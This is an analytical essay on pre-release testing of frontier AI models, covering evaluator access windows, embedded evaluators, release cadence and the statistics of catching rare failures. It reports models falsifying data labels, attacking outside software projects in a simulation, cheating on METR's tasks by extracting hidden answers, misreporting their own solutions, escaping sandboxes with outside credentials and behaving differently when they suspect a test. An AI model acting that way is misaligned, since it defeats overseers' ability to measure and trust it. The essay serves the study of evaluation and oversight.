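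Not every evaluator got the final model during the long testing period, either. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested GPT-4 before release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's conclusion that it would still need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the released model's risks. At that stage, METR had only informal arrangements with the laboratories.

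GPT-4o is a slightly better comparison, because OpenAI disclosed that red-teamers had various snapshots of the model from early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch. Four months after that launch, METR had o1-preview for six days. The difference may not reflect a sudden fall in testing time, because the red-teamers were probing successive snapshots while METR was running a set of measured tasks on a nearly finished model.

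Following one evaluator over time is more informative. METR's testing periods grew from about a week in late 2024 and early 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The increase came in the months after the *Financial Times* reported that testing time had collapsed. The British institute had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. SecureBio had eight calendar days with GPT-5.5, then six with Astra.

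Every 2026 window in the table is eight days or shorter, but the apparent decline could come partly from a change in who disclosed a figure. METR, which had the longest windows in 2025, is missing from the 2026 rows. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and its published summary does not say how long it had.

Missing figures could bias the record in either direction. An evaluator who had to rush has a reason to say so, which would make the disclosed windows shorter than is typical. A laboratory that gave an outsider two days, or no access at all, has a reason to leave the number out. The table also omits all of the laboratories' own testing and some work by close partners. Microsoft's red team, for example, spent several weeks on GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and hardly independent.

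Outside evaluators already had very short windows by September 2024, and nobody has since disclosed a pre-release window nearly as long as GPT-4's testing. The evidence supports this limited claim, but not the stronger one in the headlines. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects this to get worse.

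### Claude Opus 4.6 and the missing assessment

The clearest example of a window that was too short is Apollo Research's alignment testing of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo looks for strategic deception and sabotage, such as a model hiding information that its developer would want to know. It received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, miclchen reports. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, which left Apollo twelve days at most, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than the dates suggest.

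Apollo decided that it could not reach a useful conclusion in that time. According to Anthropic's system card, developing the necessary experiments would have taken Apollo "a significant amount of time", so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic still released the model. It had its own long alignment assessment to rely on, and the British government institute had tested the model for three working days and the American one for a week.

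Apollo's decision at least prevented a misunderstanding. If it had run its existing tests and reported finding little, many readers would have taken this as a sign that the model was safe. But Anthropic lost only one outside opinion and kept its release date.

Seven months later Apollo had even less time with Astra, only three days, but it did publish results. For two of those days it could run the model at high volume and read its reasoning. In one of its six test environments, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs (0.17%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs.

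Apollo warned that these low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing window was limited and the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo had enough data, with 30,000 runs of a single task, but it needed tests that the model would mistake for real work. Running the existing tests faster does not produce those. This limits OpenAI's argument from automation, at least for tests that people still have to invent.

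The British institute also left work on Astra unfinished. It built a new test from recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. In the simulation, Astra faced a hard hacking exercise, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. The institute could not yet tell whether Astra behaved this way only because it suspected a simulation, and the follow-up experiments were still running when OpenAI published the system card and released the model.

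The institute had also hoped to test whether a monitor would catch Astra misbehaving during long tasks with tools, but did not complete those tests. SecureBio cut the scope of its evaluation after OpenAI agreed to give it five business days, and then received only four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators follow, testers often need 20 business days or more.

Sometimes an evaluator finds that the test itself needs fixing. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length measured in human working time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. More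 time with the model would help here only if METR could use it to rebuild the tasks.

### Moving evaluators inside the laboratory

In the same report, METR described another weakness of short evaluations before each release. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding its misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would notice worse. But if later models seemed better behaved, they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine whether this has happened, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

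METR had already tried longer work of this kind. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and METR published the results in March 2026. In October it published the results of a similar exercise for OpenAI, done with a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Both exercises found new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. In October and November, METR also published reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report. None of this work had to finish before a model's launch date.

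In September, Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators within the company. Its arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October 2026, gives six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks.

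METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but may demand redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, but not reveal what was removed. These terms improve on METR's earlier agreements with OpenAI. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR said OpenAI had not used its review to change any conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR also disclosed in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI had required approval of that report.

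Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access afterwards.

By late November the arrangement with METR was about six weeks old. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that METR had published a finding that month about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. Anthropic was about to sell shares and might have preferred to control the wording on that subject.

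### What OpenAI has done on its pledge

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access" to match Anthropic's commitment. Some of the engagements with OpenAI's four assessors, announced on 16 November, are long compared with a pre-release window. Apollo had three days with Astra. According to thezvi, six people from Apollo will now work within OpenAI for four months, and Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests, with about eight more planned for early 2027.

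METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to technical help than to inspection.

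The agreements also limit what the assessors can see. Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may also withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. They may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

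Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that such conversations help outsiders find their blind spots. An assessor who has to name a document before seeing it will struggle to discover a problem nobody has mentioned.

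OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models most important for judging its safety claims. That may be true for the questions OpenAI has agreed to, but thezvi notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main task.

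OpenAI's recent firing of three safety employees adds to the doubts. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside groups investigating the July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Korbak now calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and says the company is quietly retreating from it. OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration, and thezvi thinks the firings could discourage other employees from being open with the new assessors.

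OpenAI has therefore kept its pledge better on time than on access. More time inside the company should still help with the next release, because an evaluator who already knows the systems can start testing a new model sooner. But it does not guarantee any time with that model. Apollo could finish four months of good work on earlier models and again have three days with the one OpenAI wants to launch.

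### Dependence on the companies they assess

The laboratories choose who evaluates them and can end most of these arrangements when they like. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who insists on a month may get no access, and the laboratory can ask somebody less demanding. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to set how extensive they must be.

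METR has tried to limit its financial dependence on AI companies. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them, which it also uses for its other research. METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Donations make it somewhat less dependent on them, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Access to unreleased models is harder to replace than funding because only the companies have those models.

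Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, so they cannot, for example, hold its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Yet the first embedded partner it announced was the consulting firm Accenture, which has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to companies. Neither firm mentioned the possible conflict in its press release.

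Personal ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff, and that people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, thinks this is partly a result of expertise, because people who know enough to do the work have usually met. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against the risk of bias.

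## Why do new models appear so often, and does that rule out a long test?

OpenAI released seven main models between August 2025 and September 2026, with a median gap of eight weeks. Testers who spent three months on each model would still have been testing one when the next was ready. A laboratory can still run three-month tests by testing two models at once, but this costs more. The extra cost depends on how short the gaps are, and the reasons for the short gaps affect whether they will last.

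### The gaps between releases

| OpenAI model | Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |

The table leaves out GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Adding it would split the longest gap in two, but the median gap would still be 56 days. The table also leaves out specialised versions such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so OpenAI's testers had more models to deal with than these seven.

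The gaps between releases used to be longer. GPT-4o came fourteen months after GPT-4, though OpenAI updated GPT-4 in the meantime. But the gaps have not kept shrinking. The shortest was in early 2026, and the two latest are both longer than the 49 days before GPT-5.5. OpenAI would have kept up about the same pace with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it shelved that model.

Anthropic's releases are harder to count because the company sells several lines of models at once. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after two to three months, and Opus 4.8 followed Opus 4.7 after six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dates Opus 5.5 to 22 September 2026, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, 48 days later. Anthropic announced its pause in general releases three weeks after that.

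Google may have been releasing models even faster. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, or about one every eleven days. But this is a weak source for release dates, and the four may be different-sized versions of one generation, so comparing eleven days with OpenAI's 56 would be unwise.

More frequent releases do not necessarily mean faster progress, since a laboratory can deliver a year's improvement in two large steps or ten small ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* includes a calculation that fills in the time between record-breaking models, because otherwise "a higher cadence of releases mechanically looks like faster progress".

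The same research group publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The lead on that index changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. A 90-day test would therefore usually last longer than a laboratory's time in first place.

### Several models from one base

Pre-training a new base model is a large project, but a laboratory can also do further post-training on a base model it already has and release the result as a new model. Outsiders can rarely tell which it has done.

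Anthropic's recent schedule gives some evidence that releases do not have to wait for a new base model. The company moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January but still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three other, unreleased models finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Anthropic was evidently finishing models about as often as it released them, or more often.

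On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) noticed that two of the unreleased models in a replotted version of METR's chart of Anthropic's progress had the same dates as public ones. dprkay took each pair to be different checkpoints of one pre-trained model. The scores within a pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 index points, about three weeks' progress at Anthropic's recent pace. The matching dates make a shared pre-trained model plausible, but it is still a guess.

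Reinforcement learning has also made post-training a faster source of improvement. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the length of tasks models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the computing budget. Until then, a laboratory can get large gains by spending more on post-training, which gives it a reason to update its models often. That reason would weaken as the gains from extra post-training shrink.

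New base models can still produce the biggest jumps. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that an unusual amount of training compute may explain the large rise in scores with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Leaked information described Mythos as part of a new tier of models larger than Opus. If compute explains the rise, later models may improve more slowly again.

The time between releases has shortened partly because each release is a smaller step. The best models on Epoch's index have recently improved by roughly 15 points a year, which amounts to 2.3 points in 56 days and 5.2 points in 126 days. A laboratory can release twice as often without speeding up its research if each step is half as large. Robert Trager pointed out that smaller steps also suit iterative deployment.

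### How much AI speeds up development

Laboratories may also be finishing models sooner because AI does more of the work. Anthropic has published the most evidence for this. Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* describes a recurring test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

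These figures are Anthropic's own, are unaudited, and measure only parts of the job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. More code helps only if somebody also chooses good experiments and has the computing power to run them.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure the effect on the finished product. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but they did not try out the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or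 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It does not cover METR's choice of models or its assumptions about task difficulty. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

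When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The estimate also depends on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks one could argue from the public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The newer internal models make that harder to believe, though dprkay found that a jump plus a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier slope, also fit the data quite well.

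METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it called this estimate substantially uncertain, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster.

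Anthropic's statements seem to conflict with METR's result. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September it still saw no sustained doubling, and thezvi reports that the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Only six weeks later, METR announced its estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up.

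The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. Benzinga (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast the same research would go without AI. METR compared the growth of model scores with their growth in an earlier period, so its figure includes every cause of the change. If scores rose 1.9 times as fast and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic could then be right that AI had not doubled its research speed, even though its models were improving nearly twice as fast as before.

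Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration in index scores at 1.7, and that METR got 1.9 because it included newer unreleased models. A year of scores is also a short record for calling a doubling sustained.

But different definitions do not entirely excuse the August report. Brinsa found that the private version expressed less certainty than the public one. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that the true figure might plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that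 the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A laboratory that measures its own acceleration a few months late may therefore decide how much to test based on an outdated idea of how fast its models are changing.

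Employees' impressions are weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive in October. METR gave these answers little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey after finding that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Even someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may wait weeks for a training run.

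Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold speed-up of labour, a more modest claim of this kind, would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including the hours spent thinking and in meetings. The author considers this very unlikely.

Naam raises a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which looked at how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and found that models did far worse on messy research work than benchmarks suggest. By OpenAI's figures, the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts had predicted. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do research on its own, but it doesn't refute METR's finding, because Anthropic's staff said the acceleration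 came mainly from AI assisting people.

METR may be right, but it measured how fast scores grew, not how often companies released models. Doubling the speed of development would halve the time between Anthropic's releases only if each model improved on the last by as much as before. The company could instead make bigger improvements at the old interval, or leave more models unreleased. The gaps between OpenAI's releases after December 2025 don't shorten steadily, so they don't match a steady rise in AI help. AI is probably speeding up progress, but post-training and smaller steps between models explain the frequent releases more directly.

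### Competition and money

Laboratories can now finish new models quickly, and they release them because of competition. Amodei has said that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A model that would put a company in front loses some of its value each week the company waits to release it.

Delaying a release costs a company more as its revenue grows. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. In the part of 2026 he covers, it was growing at an annual rate of eight times. Companies can also use the added revenue to buy more computing power to train the next model.

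At that growth rate, revenue rises by about two-thirds in 90 days. If a company's sales depended entirely on its newest model, releasing every model 90 days later would leave its revenue about 40% lower on any given date. The real loss would be smaller, because customers keep paying for older models and many do not switch straight away. But even a fraction of that loss gives a finance department a strong argument against a longer test.

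A company can still decide to accept the loss. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In his November essay, he claimed that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its lead at many points for the sake of its mission. thezvi agrees that it sometimes does this, but says that at other times it doesn't. Competition pressures a company to release sooner but doesn't force it to, whereas a shortage of trained models would make an earlier release impossible.

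Evidence about companies' motives for releasing models so often is mostly indirect. Tech Trenches points out that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. A company preparing to sell shares would like to have new products, but the models may also have been ready by then for ordinary technical reasons.

### A 90-day test on a 56-day cycle

Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every 56 days and tests each one for 90 days before release. The average number of models under test is the length of the test divided by the interval between models, or 90 ÷ 56, which is about 1.6. The laboratory would have two models under test for 34 days of each 56-day cycle and one for the other 22.

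Each model would be at least 90 days old when customers got it. If the frontier advances by 15 points a year, it moves 15 × 90 ÷ 365, or about 3.7 points, during the test. The table shows the same calculation for shorter and longer tests. It also covers a 28-day interval between releases, the shortest at OpenAI, and a faster pace of 29 points a year. The faster pace is dprkay's figure for Anthropic's recent progress on Anthropic's own version of the index.

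| Length of test | Models under test, one every 56 days | Models under test, one every 28 days | Points gained at 15 a year | Points gained at 29 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 90 days | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 180 days | 3.2 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 14.3 |

A fixed delay before every release would make customers wait longer only once, for the first model it applied to. After that, new models would arrive as often as before. If OpenAI had added 90 days to every release after GPT-5, GPT-5.2 would have come out on 11 March 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex on 6 May and Astra on 2 December. The wait for GPT-5.2 would have grown to 216 days, but the gaps between these three models would have stayed the same.

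Real releases are less regular than the calculation assumes, so a testing team needs some spare capacity. On the same imaginary schedule, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 would all have been in testing between 5 and 11 March. Outside evaluators who work with several laboratories would face larger peaks in workload, especially if rivals finished their models at about the same time.

Testing every model need not take an enormous number of people. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. A project of that size for every model on a 56-day cycle would take around 180 person-weeks a year, or roughly four full-time jobs at each laboratory. A thorough alignment test might need several such teams, and few people are qualified to join them. Salaries would still cost little for a company that can afford to train frontier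 models.

Computing power could be a tighter limit. Testing uses chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model, and long tasks occupy them for days at a time. A laboratory could spread the runs over the 90 days, but then testers would have less time to study the results and try again.

A long test probably harms a laboratory most by weakening its competitive position. If only one laboratory waits 90 days, its rivals will usually have taken the lead before it releases its model. If they all wait, customers get models about 3.7 points behind the best finished ones, but the laboratories' ranking need not change. A company therefore loses much less from the same test when its competitors have to do it too.

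A laboratory running a long test also needs a rule for what to do when testers find a fault. Suppose they discover a serious one on day 80 of a 90-day test and the laboratory retrains the model. If the 90 days start again, the model will be at least 170 days old on release, and three newer ones will already exist. The laboratory might sensibly abandon the old model and correct the next, which would be 24 days into its own test. In that case the long test would still be useful, because testers would have 66 days left to look for the same fault in the successor.

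Delaying a release does not by itself slow development. While a finished model awaits release, staff can use it to build the next one, and the laboratory's internal models may move further ahead of those known to outsiders. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period restricts part of that use, but its length need not depend on how long testing before release takes.

### One long test per generation

Laboratories could reduce the burden of testing by giving each new generation a long test and each later update a short one. The short test would compare the update with an earlier model on the same tasks to detect changes. Anthropic's alignment argument for Mythos 5.2 already worked somewhat like this.

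Testing each of the six OpenAI models after GPT-5 for 90 days would add up to 540 days. If Astra counts as a new generation and the other five as updates, one 90-day test for Astra and a 14-day comparison for each update would add up to 160 days. The comparisons would not overlap, since the shortest gap between releases was 28 days.

That calculation relies on version numbers, which OpenAI chooses. A model's name or number may not show whether it has a new base or an old one with more post-training. dprkay had to compare dates on a chart to guess which Anthropic models were related. If only new base models required long tests, evaluators would have to know when a laboratory had trained one, and the laboratory would have a reason to describe a big change as an update.

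A more serious difficulty is that post-training can change a model's behaviour without a new base model. A model whose reward depends on passing tests may learn to cheat on them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated often in METR's tests, was numbered as only an update, but a full test of GPT-5 eleven months earlier would have been poor evidence about Sol's cheating.

A short comparison can catch such a change if testers already know what to look for. A comparison with its predecessor was enough to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. But a new kind of misbehaviour may not appear in any of the old tasks. For example, extra training on long jobs with software tools could change what a model does after several days of work without changing its answers to the usual test questions.

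Small changes can also add up. Suppose each update makes a model misbehave 40% more often, and the short test can detect only increases of 50% or more. After five updates, the model would misbehave more than five times as often as the original, even though every update had passed. Small increases are even harder to detect when the behaviour is rare. If a model falsifies data in 0.17% of runs, as Astra did in Apollo's test, a sample of 1,000 runs would produce about two cases, and a 40% rise would add less than one.

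Laboratories could prevent some of this by comparing every update with the last fully tested model as well as with the version just before it. They could also require another full test after a new kind of reinforcement learning, a large change in the tools the model may use, or an unexplained difference in a short test. These conditions depend on what has changed in the model, so a laboratory could not avoid a full test by giving the update a smaller version number.

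They could add a limit on how much a model may improve before it needs another full test. If the limit were five index points, progress of 15 points a year would require a full test about every four months, which is enough time for a 90-day test. Progress of 29 points a year would require one about every nine weeks, so 90-day tests would overlap again.

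## What would a longer test find that a short one misses?

Testing a new generation of models for 90 days instead of 14 gives a laboratory's testers almost eleven more weeks. How much more they find depends on what was slowing them down. If they were short of chips, the laboratory could lend them more and get the same results within days. But more chips don't help testers who are waiting for an eight-day task to finish, or who have not yet thought of the right experiment.

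### Compute, elapsed time and people

Computing power limits the speed of tests that consist of many short, separate runs. Apollo ran one task 30,000 times in its few days with Astra, and with ten times as many chips it could have run it 300,000 times. Most fixed sets of questions work the same way, so a laboratory can pay for faster results.

Other work takes calendar time because its steps have to happen in order. When testers find a fault, the laboratory retrains the model, and the testers then check that the fault has gone and that the repair hasn't caused a new one. If each round took two weeks, a 14-day test would have room for one round and a 90-day test for six. Extra chips may shorten the retraining, but testers still have to wait for it to finish before they can check the repair.

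Some faults seem to take several rounds of work to fix. Anthropic tests whether its models will break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, using more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model can solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A longer test of Mythos 5 might have let Anthropic achieve some of that reduction before customers had the model.

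People have to invent experiments, read what the model did and decide what it means. Apollo's new assessment inside OpenAI will take six people four months, or 24 person-months. Doing the same amount of work in three days would take about 240 people, none of whom could build on what the others had found.

A longer test gives testers time to read the model's runs closely. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running an unfinished cheating benchmark on the new model. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, against roughly 30% for Opus 5.5, and almost never in most of the environments. After skimming the runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, peralice suspected that the grader was wrong. On closer reading, peralice found that the model had misreported its own solutions. It claimed to have used slightly different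 numbers from those in its code, and the difference was large enough to change what the solution did. peralice spent only a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative, but a tester with one afternoon would probably have recorded a fault in the grader.

### How many runs it takes to catch a rare failure

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its conversations. The chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If testers see no misbehaviour in 3,000 conversations, they can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

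Testers need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations. If customers hold 100 million conversations a day with the released model, they will reach three million in about 43 minutes, and the behaviour will occur about 100 times a day.

A test of three million conversations would be large but possible. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million real conversations with four OpenAI models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. If rare failures happen within a single short exchange, a laboratory can look for them by spending more on computing, so rarity alone is not a reason to test for months.

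Even if a longer test produces a rare failure, someone still has to notice it. If an automated grader wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, a test of three million conversations with one real failure would produce about 3,000 false alarms. A person who spent two minutes on each flagged conversation would need about 100 hours to check them all. If the grader also missed half of all real failures, testers would need six million conversations instead of three million to expect to catch one.

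Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 responses from a released model. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten unknown kinds. Under those conditions, they could rule out only behaviours more common than about 29 in a million. The simple 3/n formula would have given about four in a million. At 100 million responses a day, the audit could have missed a behaviour that occurs almost 2,900 times a day.

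Even a test of a million conversations would probably miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues use the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A test of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including it, but it would happen about ten times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

### When the prompts differ from real use

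The 3/n formula assumes that testers draw their conversations at random from the ones the model will have after release. They usually can't, because those conversations have not happened yet. Instead, they write prompts themselves, generate them with another model, or pick difficult ones from past use.

Suppose the test prompts cover 99.9% of the ways people will use a model, and the model never fails on them. If it always fails on the remaining 0.1%, it will fail 100,000 times in 100 million conversations. Testers could run the same prompts for another year without finding these failures. Apollo's 20,000 clean runs of Astra have the same limitation. They give an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of false data labels, but only for one simulated research task with one set of instructions.

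Failure rates on hard prompts can be far from those in real use, as OpenAI's data show. One of its standard tests consists of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both had zero failures on the prompts about extremism, but the rate of extremist content in live use rose about 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, from roughly 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 responses. The test also overstated how often GPT-5 produced hateful content. The model failed on 11.7% of the prompts about hate, but only about 0.011% of its real responses were hateful, a thousandth of the test rate.

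Hard prompts are still useful because they show what a model does under pressure and produce failures that a random sample might miss. But they can't be used to estimate how often customers will see those failures.

Real use also changes from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than it changed between that model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation. A sample from a single week can therefore mislead. More weeks of data from the old model would help, and a laboratory can collect them before the new model is ready. But old conversations do not include the requests that people will make only because the new model can do something the old one could not.

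### Tasks that run for days

Evaluators can run millions of short conversations, but long tasks are harder to test, partly because evaluators do not have enough of them. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, which requires tasks that the model sometimes fails. In May 2026, it said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To add longer tasks, people would need to write them, check that the model cannot cheat on them, and work out how long each one takes a human.

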